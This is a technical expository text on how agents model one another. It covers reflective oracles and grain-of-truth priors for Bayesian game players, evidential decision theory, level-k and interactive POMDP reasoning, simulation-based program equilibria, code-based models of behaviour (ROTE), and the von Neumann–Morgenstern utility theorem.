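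The same example illustrates why reflective oracles exist. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to the contrary machine's query. If $q$ is below one half, the machine outputs 1 more often than not, so the rule requires $q=1$. If $q$ is above one half, the rule requires $q=0$. At one half, any value from 0 to 1 is permitted. A graph of the permitted values against $q$ therefore steps down from 1 to 0, with a vertical line at one half. That line crosses the diagonal, where the permitted value equals $q$. If the oracle could not randomise, the graph would have no vertical line and would jump over the diagonal.

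The general proof does this for all queries at once. We start with any complete set of answer probabilities, work out what every machine would do with an oracle that used them, and find which answers the rule would then permit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule permits at least one set of probabilities when we start from that set. This proves that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't give a way to build one.

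Matching pennies now has a solution. Suppose the matcher and the mismatcher know each other's programs, and let $p$ be the probability that the matcher plays heads and $q$ the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher wins with probability $q$ if she plays heads and $1-q$ if she plays tails. She therefore only needs to ask the oracle whether $q$ is greater than one half, and play heads if the answer is yes. The mismatcher asks whether $p$ is greater than one half, and plays tails if the answer is yes.

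If $q$ were greater than one half, the matcher would always play heads, the mismatcher would always play tails, and $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were less than one half, both players would do the opposite and $q$ would be 1. Both results contradict the assumption, so $q$ must be one half, and the same reasoning applies to $p$. Any reflective oracle must therefore answer each player's query with a separate fair coin toss, so both players randomise evenly even though neither program includes a coin toss.

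### From the oracle to a prior

In this example, the players knew each other's programs. To cover players who must learn, Leike and colleagues built a class of possible environments. An agent's environment is everything outside it, including the other agents. They listed every probabilistic Turing machine with access to one fixed reflective oracle and treated each machine as a possible environment. When a machine may fail to halt, repeated queries to the oracle with different values of $p$ converge on a complete set of probabilities for its outputs.

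An agent's prior gives every environment on the list a positive weight, for example by giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions, as AIXI does. The agent's prediction is the weighted average of the environments' predictions. A machine with the oracle can compute this average, so it is also on the list.

The harder step is choosing the best action. An agent can estimate the values of two actions more and more precisely, but if they are exactly equal, it will never find this out and might go on comparing them forever. Leike and colleagues solved this with the oracle. Given two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ whose values $V$ lie between 0 and 1, they construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

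$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr]$$

and query whether this is greater than one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If they are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may return either answer, but then either action is best.

So a machine with the oracle can carry out a Bayesian agent's best policy. Any computable game that contains such agents is therefore on the list of environments, and each agent's prior gives that game positive probability. The class also contains every computable policy, so it is far larger than the list of policies for the prisoner's dilemma.

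This avoids Nachbar's theorem because the class lacks his third property, the one about deterministic policies. The class contains a policy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about the $t$-th machine on the list and does the opposite of what that machine would do. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on the list, and so eventually makes a move to which this contrary policy gives probability zero.

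The reply to Foster and Young is less satisfying. Wyeth and colleagues note that the class is countable, so it cannot include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the exact probabilities enough to make the two actions in matching pennies exactly equal in value. The two results are therefore consistent, but only because they concern different games. Foster and Young's theorem still holds for players whose tastes vary continuously. Both results make unrealistic assumptions, since no finite creature has either tastes specified to infinitely many decimal places or a reflective oracle.

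### When play converges

Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to Bayesian agents in a known repeated game if they all knew the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 paper's three authors, later said that the paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They supplied the missing proof by constructing a policy in the class that gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed share of the probability that any other policy in the class gives it. Each player uses this policy as her model of each opponent. They also showed that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care very little about future rounds end up randomising approximately evenly.

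If the players don't know which game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the matcher repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third, although either could win every round by changing policy. Neither changes because each one's prior gives very high probability to never getting any reward again after a departure from its current policy. Both players correctly predict what they see, but neither tries another policy, so neither discovers that its beliefs about departures are wrong.

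Thompson sampling makes the agents experiment. Each agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, rather than averaging over all of them, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. It keeps each choice long enough to cover most of the future value. If every round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, covering half of that value takes 7 rounds and covering 99 per cent takes 44. The fraction covered rises towards 100 per cent as the game goes on, so the trials get longer.

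Leike and colleagues used this method to obtain their main convergence result, which Leike proved in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In any computable game with any finite number of players, even if the game never repeats, the probability that each player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. The players needn't know the game, or even that other players exist, but they all have to use suitable policies and the same oracle. They also learn only about situations that come up, so a player may still respond badly after a move that nobody has made before.

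### Agents that predict themselves

The agents described so far predict the world but choose their own actions without predicting them. Wyeth and colleagues also apply their method to Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI has a prior over the policies it might be following, predicts its future actions from that prior, and picks the current action that looks best if it then acts as predicted. For this to work well, the prior should include the policy that this procedure produces, which is another grain of truth problem. Catt and colleagues assumed that such a prior existed, and Wyeth and colleagues constructed one with a reflective oracle.

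Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Each hypothesis in their framework is a "universe", which gives probabilities both for what the agent will observe and for what it will do. When the agent takes an action $a$ after a history $h$, it updates the weight $w$ of each universe $\lambda$ as it would after any other observation:

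$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's prediction of its own action, averaged over all the universes. A universe in which the action was likely gains weight, and so do its predictions about other agents.

Ann and Bob play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Ann thinks she and Bob may run similar programs, so she gives probability 0.4 to a universe in which both cooperate, 0.4 to one in which both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two in which they act differently. Under the formula, her probability that Bob cooperates is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, if she cooperates and 0.2 if she defects. She therefore cooperates, because her expected payoff is 2.4 if she does and 1.8 if she defects.

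This is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what you should expect if you learned that you had taken it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. A causal reasoner with the same beliefs would put the probability that Bob cooperates at 0.5 whatever she did. She would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so she would defect. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using the evidential theory: it opens new routes to cooperation, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions. The first reason will not persuade a causal decision theorist, who thinks that cooperating in this game is a mistake, and the second is about ease of computation rather than rationality.

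The beliefs in this example were stipulated, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that similar ones follow from a preference for short descriptions. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to write down. If another agent's program were drawn independently from the same prior, the chance that it was an exact copy would be about $2^{-1000}$. But the description of a universe that contains the program twice needs only one copy of the code and an instruction to run it again. If that instruction takes ten bits, the agent should assign a probability of very roughly one in a thousand to the other agent being a copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, under a prior of this kind, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

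They also prove that such agents, if they have a grain of truth, converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects may never learn how similar agents would have behaved if it had cooperated. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires extra conditions.

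The framework also requires what Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty, meaning that an agent must give positive probability to every action it could take. Otherwise, the expected result of an action it was certain not to take would be undefined. To supply the grain of truth, they extend reflective oracles to these agents and prove that an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, exists. This predictor can make predictions about universes whose inhabitants also use it.

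### What a bounded agent still lacks

Fallenstein and colleagues' proof does not show how to find a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that one of these oracles is limit computable. A program can produce a series of guesses at each of the oracle's answer probabilities, and the guesses converge to the right value. One can stop the program at any time and use the latest guess, but cannot know how far off it is.

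Their program searches through tables of answers. At level $k$, a table covers the first $k$ queries and gives each answer probability as a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The program runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps using the table, and rejects the table if it already breaks the rule for reflective oracles. Otherwise it tries to extend the table to the next level, and backtracks if no extension passes. Each level has finitely many tables, so the program can revise each answer only finitely many times before the answer settles to within that level's precision. But the number of possible tables grows quickly, to about $10^{30}$ by level ten.

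No ordinary computation can approximate the oracle's answers with a known margin of error. If one could, the contrary machine could calculate the oracle's answer instead of querying it, and then reliably do the opposite. Limit computability is little help to the driver at the junction, who has about two seconds to decide, because a guess that will be right eventually may still be badly wrong after a billion steps.

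The agents also need to share an oracle. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, and the drivers are safe if both pull to their own left or both pull to their own right. Each driver queries the oracle about whether the other is more likely than not to pull left, then pulls left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. With one reflective oracle both drivers go left, with another both go right, and with a third each chooses at random. If one driver used the first oracle and the other used the second, each would be certain but wrong about what the other was about to do, and they would crash. A shared oracle therefore provides part of what the players were supposed to learn, since it settles in advance which of several consistent sets of expectations they will have.

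Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to justify for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Drivers share a convention about which side to take, but they don't have one for every situation in which they have to predict each other. A bounded agent has to end the regress some other way, for instance by reasoning only a few levels deep or by stopping a simulation at random.

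## Modelling another agent with limited computation

In two seconds, the driver at the junction can't follow every thought the other driver might have about him, so he needs a smaller model of her. He might reason one or two levels deep and stop, or group together the states of mind that would lead her to do the same thing. He might even ignore her mind and rely on a rule about how cars behave at junctions. How small can such a model be before it stops being useful, and how much of it must describe what she wants?

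### Stopping after a few levels

In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, and such players average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22.2. Each further level multiplies the guess by two thirds, so a level-10 player picks about 0.9. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0.

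Picking 0 is usually a mistake, though. If the other players average 30, the best guess is about 20, and a player who picks 0 loses to anyone who stopped at level 2. A player does best by reasoning one level further than the others, so she needs to know how far they go. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, found that an average of 1.5 levels fits the data from many games. They assumed that levels follow a Poisson distribution, which with this average puts about 22 per cent of people at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2 and the rest higher. They also assumed that each player expects a mixture of all the levels below her own. A level-2 player then expects two level-0 players for every three level-1 players, so she predicts an average of 40 and picks 26.7 instead of 22.2.

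Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, developed a version for decisions that unfold over time, the interactive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent has a probability for each possible state of the physical world. In an interactive POMDP, it has a probability for each combination of a physical state and a model of the other agent. For an agent $i$ that faces an agent $j$, the set of these combinations is

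$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

where $S$ contains the physical states and $M_j$ the possible models of $j$. Each model has three parts: what $j$ has observed so far, a policy that gives probabilities for $j$'s actions after any series of observations, and a description of how the environment produces those observations. Agent $i$ updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time.

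Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi divide the models of $j$ into two classes, subintentional and intentional. Subintentional models ascribe no beliefs or goals to $j$. The simplest gives all of $j$'s actions equal probability. A more powerful one is a finite state controller, which switches between a few internal states according to what $j$ observes. Intentional models ascribe beliefs and preferences to $j$ and assume that it acts rationally on them, so they formalize Dennett's intentional stance.

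Agent $j$'s beliefs may include models of $i$, which contain beliefs about $j$, and so on. If the nesting never ends, a computer can only approach the optimal solution. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define a version with finitely many levels. The agent at the bottom level has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise.

The example is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The payoff is 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening for a growl, which indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. At first the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. One growl from the left raises the probability that it is there to 0.85, but opening the right door would still have an expected value of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so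 it is better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected value of opening the right door to 6.7.

Now add a second player, and suppose that whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger is equally likely to end up on either side. An agent that treats the other player as noise might assume that each door has a 10 per cent chance of opening on every turn. On that assumption, the tiger may have moved between the two growls, so the probability rises only to 0.95 and the value of opening falls to 4.8. An agent with an intentional model can infer that the other player is still listening, because she faces the same payoffs and has also heard only one growl. The second growl is then worth as much as it was without her.

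The computation needed for this precision grows quickly. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represent beliefs by random samples and repeat the sampling at every level. If each belief takes 100 samples, and each sample contains another belief of 100 samples, two layers of belief take 10,000 samples and three take a million. Sampling also doesn't reduce the number of possible plans. With three actions and two possible growls, there are 3 plans of one step, 27 of two steps and 2,187 of three. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a different method that addresses the growth in plans, but its beliefs grow exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

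Stopping at a fixed level also introduces an error that more computing power can't remove. A level-2 agent considers only agents at lower levels. If two level-2 agents meet, each assumes it has thought further than the other and gives the other's true model zero probability, so neither agent's prior contains a grain of truth.

### Merging models that predict the same behaviour

Many different models of another agent lead to the same prediction. Suppose the other player in the tiger game has one turn left. Her probability that the tiger is on the left could be any number from 0 to 1, which gives infinitely many models. But she will open the right door if this probability is above 0.9, open the left door if it is below 0.1, and otherwise listen, so three models are enough to predict what she will do.

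Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) used this idea, which they called behavioural equivalence, to solve interactive POMDPs exactly. The reduction in the number of models multiplies across levels. Ten candidate models at each of three levels give 1,000 combinations, but grouping them into three classes at each level leaves only 27.

Equivalent models have to agree on the whole plan, not only the next action. With two turns left, a player who gives the left side a probability of 0.5 and one who gives it 0.85 will both listen. If both then hear a growl from the left, the first raises the probability to 0.85 and still prefers to listen, while the second raises it to 0.97 and opens the right door. For longer plans, there can be almost as many classes as plans. Before merging models, the modeller also has to solve them, or at least find the boundaries between classes. The modeller can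 test whether two models are equivalent because the plans have a fixed length, but no general method can do this for two arbitrary programs.

Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, went further by considering what the modeller stands to gain or lose. They merged models that predict the same behaviour, then models that predict different behaviour but leave the modeller equally well off, and finally models whose differences would leave the modeller worse off by less than some chosen amount. For example, the driver at the junction needs to know whether the oncoming car will cut across, but not whether it will then go to the supermarket or the school. Like Wentworth's abstractions, such a model keeps only information that matters elsewhere, in this case to one observer's decision.

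This matters for the compression view because merging often removes the other agent's beliefs and desires from the model. Once "she wants to go to the supermarket" and "she wants to go to the school" are in one class, the model describes only her behaviour. A different observer, such as a friend waiting at the school, would have to keep the two desires separate. The shortest adequate description of an agent therefore depends on who needs it and for what.

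### Simulating the other agent and stopping at random

A more direct way to predict a program is to run it. This is possible in program games, where each player submits a program and the programs can read each other's source code before they choose. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviewed Caspar Oesterheld, who studies these games at Carnegie Mellon University. In Oesterheld's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each program either cooperates, which gives the other player 3 dollars, or defects, which gives its own player 1 dollar, so each player gets 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect.

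The earliest solution was a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. But an extra space in one of the programs makes both defect. A program that runs its opponent and copies its move would not depend on such details, but if both players submit it, each program runs the other forever.

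Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with the $\varepsilon$-grounded Fair Bot. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, this program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each run starts another until one cooperates without simulating its opponent. Every earlier run then copies that move, so both programs always cooperate.

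The average number of runs is $1/\varepsilon$, so with a 5 per cent chance of stopping at each step, a copy needs 20 runs on average, its own and 19 simulations. About one chain in a hundred takes more than 90 runs.

A larger $\varepsilon$ saves time but makes the program easier to exploit. If the opponent cooperates with probability $p$, the Fair Bot cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$, and the opponent's expected payoff in dollars is

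$$(1-p) + 3\,[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,p] = 1 + 3\varepsilon + (2-3\varepsilon)\,p$$

This rises with $p$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below two thirds, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 3 dollars. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 per cent, a program that always defects earns its player 1.15 dollars on average and leaves the Fair Bot's player with 0.95. With $\varepsilon$ at 50 per cent, two copies of the Fair Bot need only two runs on average. Always defecting then earns 2.50 dollars on average, still less than cooperating, but leaves the Fair Bot's player with only 0.50.

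Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat. Cooperating outright corresponds to cooperating in the first round of a repeated game, and copying the simulated move corresponds to copying the opponent's last move. He also proves that other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way and keep properties such as how easy they are to exploit.

Filan thought it wasteful for two programs to go back and forth when nothing changes along the way. Oesterheld agreed, but pointed out that a compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random, without running it. It might even determine that the result is cooperation however long the chain is.

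Filan's other objection was that the Fair Bot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and earn more. Oesterheld replied that this may not be safe. Suppose the opponent picks at random between program A, which always cooperates, and program B, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with A. Defecting against A gains 1 dollar if A is the real opponent. But if the real opponent is B, B will detect the defection by simulation and defect too, which costs 2 dollars. With even odds, cooperating with A is better.

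This argument applies only if somebody chose the opponent's program strategically. Oesterheld gave the example of a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it, which nobody should reward. Filan thought this made it very important to know which things are agents, since most, such as the water bottle in front of him, are not. Oesterheld answered that one has to ask whether anyone might be simulating how one treats the bottle and acting on the result. This test differs from the compression view's, because "always cooperates" is the shortest description of both A and the rock, but the right response to each depends on how it came to be there.

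A program that tries to find out whether its opponent would cooperate even with a defector needs two simulations, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects. If each of those needs two more, the chain becomes a tree. With a 5 per cent chance of stopping, each run starts 1.9 further runs on average, and the whole tree finishes only about one time in nineteen. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, designed simulating programs that support a much wider range of outcomes than the original Fair Bot and its relatives. They proved a general result about which outcomes are possible when the programs share a source of random numbers, and showed that without one, simulation can't achieve everything that comparing source code can. The programs do better if they share something before they meet, as Bayesian players do with a shared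 oracle.

Proof-based programs instead cooperate if they can prove that the opponent cooperates. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that this still works when the programs search only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length. The method needs no random stopping, but the programs must be simple enough to prove things about. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines how a Fair Bot and a proof-based program can cooperate with each other. In the simplest case, the proof-based program searches for a proof that if it cooperates,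 so will its opponent. Such a proof exists because the Fair Bot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so both cooperate.

### A short program in place of beliefs and goals

The driver can only watch the other driver and guess at a program that would produce her behaviour, since he can't read her source code. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that in many everyday situations this program needn't mention beliefs or desires. For example, "wait for the green light, then go" usually predicts what someone will do at a pedestrian crossing, wherever they are heading.

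Their method, ROTE, gives a large language model (LLM) a record of what an agent has observed and done, and asks it to write short Python programs, normally 30, that would behave the same way. Each program's prior probability is the probability the LLM gave to its text, and ROTE updates it by Bayes' rule. A program predicts one action at each step. ROTE assigns that action probability $1-\varepsilon$ and divides the remaining $\varepsilon$ among the other actions. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1 and there were six actions, each correct prediction would multiply a program's weight by 0.9 and each wrong one by 0.02. The evidence would then favour a program that got 18 of 20 steps right over one that got 15 right by a factor of about 91,000. To predict the next action, ROTE weights each program's prediction by the program's probability.

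Jha and colleagues ran most of their tests in a small grid world with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent can stay put, move in four directions, or pick up and drop blocks. They wrote ten scripts for it, such as walking back and forth between two walls or carrying a green block to a corner. They also asked ten people to act out the scripts and 25 others to predict what came next. Another test used LLM-controlled household robots that chose among 19 tools.

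They compared ROTE with an LLM that predicts the next action directly and with AutoToM, which uses an LLM to propose beliefs and goals and then works out which actions would follow. The table gives each method's share of correct predictions, using whichever of three LLMs worked best for that method. The first two rows are for predictions several steps ahead, and the last is for a single step.

| Behaviour to predict | AutoToM | Plain LLM | ROTE |
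|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid | 0.202 | 0.340 | 0.522 |
| People in the grid | 0.156 | 0.176 | 0.329 |
| Household robots | 0.050 | 0.333 | 0.537 |

ROTE did best in every row, but the comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence about whether goals are useful for prediction, because AutoToM did too badly to represent goal-based prediction in general. A random guess is right 0.167 of the time among six actions and 0.053 of the time among 19 tools. AutoToM therefore did no better than chance with people or robots, and it got nothing right with two of the three LLMs.

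The people who made predictions are a better benchmark. Jha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between these people and ROTE, and describe ROTE's performance as human-level. With only 25 predictors, this doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. The results for individual tasks are more informative. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, while people did much better on tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

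ROTE takes a while to write its programs but runs them quickly, so it makes long predictions in far less time than methods that call an LLM at every step. After observing an agent patrol one grid, ROTE could also predict the agent's behaviour in another without revising the programs. These predictions were less accurate than those for the first grid, but more accurate than the other methods' predictions.

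Jha and colleagues also report that shorter programs tended to make more accurate predictions, although length is not used to calculate how well a program fits the observed behaviour. This is suggestive, but the method favours short programs in other ways. The LLM is instructed to write concise code, and a program's prior is the product of the probabilities of its pieces of text, so each added piece lowers the prior.

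If the shortest useful model of a person mentions no goals, the compression view seems to imply that she isn't an agent, at least while she is crossing the road. A defender could accept this, since people do many things by habit, and it isn't absurd to say that someone who walks when the light turns green shows little agency in doing so.

A better reply is that the comparison covers too little behaviour. Suppose each situation needs its own script of 200 bits, while a goal and a planning procedure together take 3,000 bits, plus 20 bits to describe each situation. The script is much shorter for a single crossing, but the goal gives the shorter description overall from the seventeenth situation onwards. The goal of reaching the station also still predicts the pedestrian's behaviour if she finds the road closed and takes the next street, even though the crossing script no longer works. The tests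 of ROTE covered short stretches of behaviour by people acting out assigned scripts, which gave an advantage to a method that looks for scripts.

A program can also contain a goal. One of the ten scripts finds the shortest path to a green block, picks the block up and carries it towards a corner, and an observer would naturally say that the agent wants the block in the corner. Jha and colleagues themselves suggest that methods based on beliefs and goals may suit agents that plan under uncertainty. In the household test, forcing the programs into rigid scripts reduced accuracy from 0.537 to 0.440 with one LLM but raised it from 0.439 to 0.510 with another, although the margins of error there were wide.

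### Do beliefs about others improve prediction?

Negotiation is a fairer test of goal-based models because people have a reason to think about what the other side wants. In *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008), 69 people played a game on a four-by-four board of coloured squares. A player moves onto a square by spending a chip of the same colour. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, each unused chip earns 10, and a player who falls short loses 25 for each remaining square. One player, the proposer, offers an exchange of chips. The responder can accept it, accept an outside offer that the proposer can't see, or refuse both.

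For example, a proposer who is one square from the goal but lacks the blue chip she needs has 15 points. If she swaps another chip for a blue one, she gets 130. If the swap also brings the responder a square closer to the goal, he goes from −10 points to 5. How much she offers depends on what she wants and on what she thinks the responder will accept.

Ficici and Pfeffer represented this by multiplying the proposer's utility for an offer by her estimate of the probability that he would accept it:

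$$EU(O) = U(O) \times P(\text{accept} \mid O)$$

The model assigns a higher probability to offers with a higher expected utility, without assuming that people always choose the best one. The utility depends on the proposer's and the responder's gains, with weights that the researchers estimated from the data. Two groups of proposers could have different weights.

Ficici and Pfeffer proved that preferences and beliefs have different effects on behaviour in this model. If an offer is so generous that the responder is sure to accept, the proposer's expected utility depends only on her preferences. Her beliefs about him affect how quickly her expected utility falls as offers become less generous. The proof assumes that proposers choose by expected utility in this way.

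The researchers compared several versions on 536 offers that they had kept out of the fitting. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the offer a person made, so lower is better. Random guessing scored 5.01, and a model without beliefs about the responder scored 4.42. Giving all proposers the same estimated beliefs about the responder reduced the score to 4.08, and letting the two groups hold different beliefs reduced it to 4.07.

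Modelling beliefs therefore improved prediction, and the compression view suggests measuring the improvement in bits. The drop from 4.42 to 4.08 saves about half a bit per offer, or roughly 264 bits over all 536. The shared beliefs add seven numbers to the model, so they are worth including if each takes fewer than about 38 bits to write down. Separate beliefs for the two groups add another seven numbers but save only about 8 more bits in total, so they aren't worth the extra length.

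A model in which proposers assume that responders share their own preferences scored 4.50, worse than the model without beliefs. People in this game evidently didn't predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, at least not in that simple way. It is less clear whether their beliefs were accurate. A model with beliefs taken from how responders actually behaved scored 4.09, and there was only slight evidence that people's beliefs differed from these ($p = 0.07$).

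In a companion paper, *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) measured how many levels of reasoning are worth modelling. They used a version of the game in which two proposers compete for one responder. A model in which the proposer has no beliefs about the other players scored 3.00, where lower is better. A model in which she thinks about the responder scored 2.84, and one in which she also thinks about the rival proposer scored 2.75. Adding the rival's thoughts about her brought no further improvement, and the computation a model needs grows exponentially with its depth. The evidence that the deepest model brings no improvement is weaker than the other results, because training that model would have taken so long that the researchers gave it weights from a simpler one.

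They then built computer proposers and tested them with 59 more people, using 45 starting positions chosen so that the models' predictions would differ. Some of these proposers made the offer that a model predicted a person would make. Those using the model that took both other players into account earned 1,739 points, about the same as the 1,693 that human proposers earned from the same positions. Those using the model without beliefs about others earned 574.

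Other computer proposers used the models to maximise their own gain, and the best of these earned 1,575 points. It reasoned about the responder and the rival in the same way as the best imitator of human offers, but its utility function was purely selfish. It made greedier offers, and responders accepted only about 15 of the 45, compared with 26 for the imitator. Ficici and Pfeffer concluded that their model of the responder overestimated the chance that greedy offers would be accepted. The imitator used the same model, but the preferences it had learned from people kept it from making such offers.

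## Replacing a preference ordering with a utility function

Ficici and Pfeffer used a few weights instead of a full ranking of the offers a proposer could make. This works only if the ranking is regular. In a small enough example, we can count how many rankings are regular.

### Counting the rankings of eight flats

Suppose someone choosing a flat cares only about whether it has a balcony, is quiet and is near a station. These three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of flat. If she is never indifferent between two kinds, her ranking is one of $8! = 40{,}320$ possible rankings, and specifying it takes about 15.3 bits.

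Now suppose she gives each feature a positive or negative weight and ranks flats by the total weight of their features. Only 96 of the 40,320 rankings can arise this way, so 6.6 bits are enough to identify hers.

To derive the 96, start with positive weights $a < b < c$ for balcony, quiet and station. Almost the whole ranking then follows:

$$0 < a < b < \{c,\ a+b\} < a+c < b+c < a+b+c$$

The only open question is whether a noisy flat near the station with no balcony ($c$) beats a quiet flat far from the station with a balcony ($a+b$), so there are two possible rankings. The three features can come in six orders of importance, and each can count for or against a flat, which gives eight choices of sign. In total there are 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 rankings, or one in every 420 possible.

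This saving comes from a regularity in the preferences, which here is that a balcony adds the same amount to every flat. Numbering the flats from 0 to 7 in order of preference gives a utility function for any ranking, but a table of eight numbers is no shorter than the ranking. Someone who likes a balcony on a quiet street but dislikes one above traffic needs an extra weight for that combination. If she has a weight for each feature, each pair and all three together, she needs seven. Seven weights can reproduce all 40,320 rankings, so they no longer give a shorter description than the ranking itself.

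A different description language could give its shortest descriptions to other rankings, but not to many. There are only 255 binary strings of seven or fewer digits, counting the empty one, so no language can describe more than about 0.6 per cent of the rankings in seven bits or fewer. The gap widens with more features: ten features give 1,024 kinds of flat, and a ranking of them takes about 8,770 bits in general but fewer than 120 if it comes from one weight per feature.

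### Preferences between gambles

A ranking doesn't settle choices between gambles, such as the driver's coin toss between a crash and arriving on time. Suppose there are five outcomes, A to E, ranked from worst to best. One action gives a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D. Another gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. With utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions average 2.4. Raising E's utility to 5 keeps the same ranking but makes the second action better, with an average of 3. Lowering it to 3.5 instead also keeps the ranking but makes the second action worse, with an average of 2.1.

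Economists once took such numbers to be amounts of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure these amounts, so social scientists should make do with rankings. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, brought the numbers back by deriving them from preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes four assumptions about an agent's preferences between gambles:

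- Completeness. Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, which excludes someone who can't rank the loss of the pyramids against the loss of the giant panda.
- Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.
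- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability, and otherwise Z, to one that gives Y with the same probability, and otherwise Z.

If all four hold, there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The numbers come from a simple procedure. Give A, the worst outcome, a utility of 0, and E, the best, a utility of 1. By continuity, there is a probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble that gives E with probability $p$ and otherwise A. That $p$ is the utility of C, and the same method works for B and D. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if we replace C, wherever it appears in a larger gamble, with its equivalent gamble between A and E. Once we have replaced B, C and D, only A and E are left, and the probability of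 E is

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ in the original gamble. This is the original gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever gamble gives E the higher probability.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, so $n$ outcomes need only $n-2$ free numbers, or three for A to E. These three numbers determine the agent's preferences between infinitely many gambles, which *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) calls the interesting part of the theorem. They take 30 bits if each is rounded to ten binary digits.

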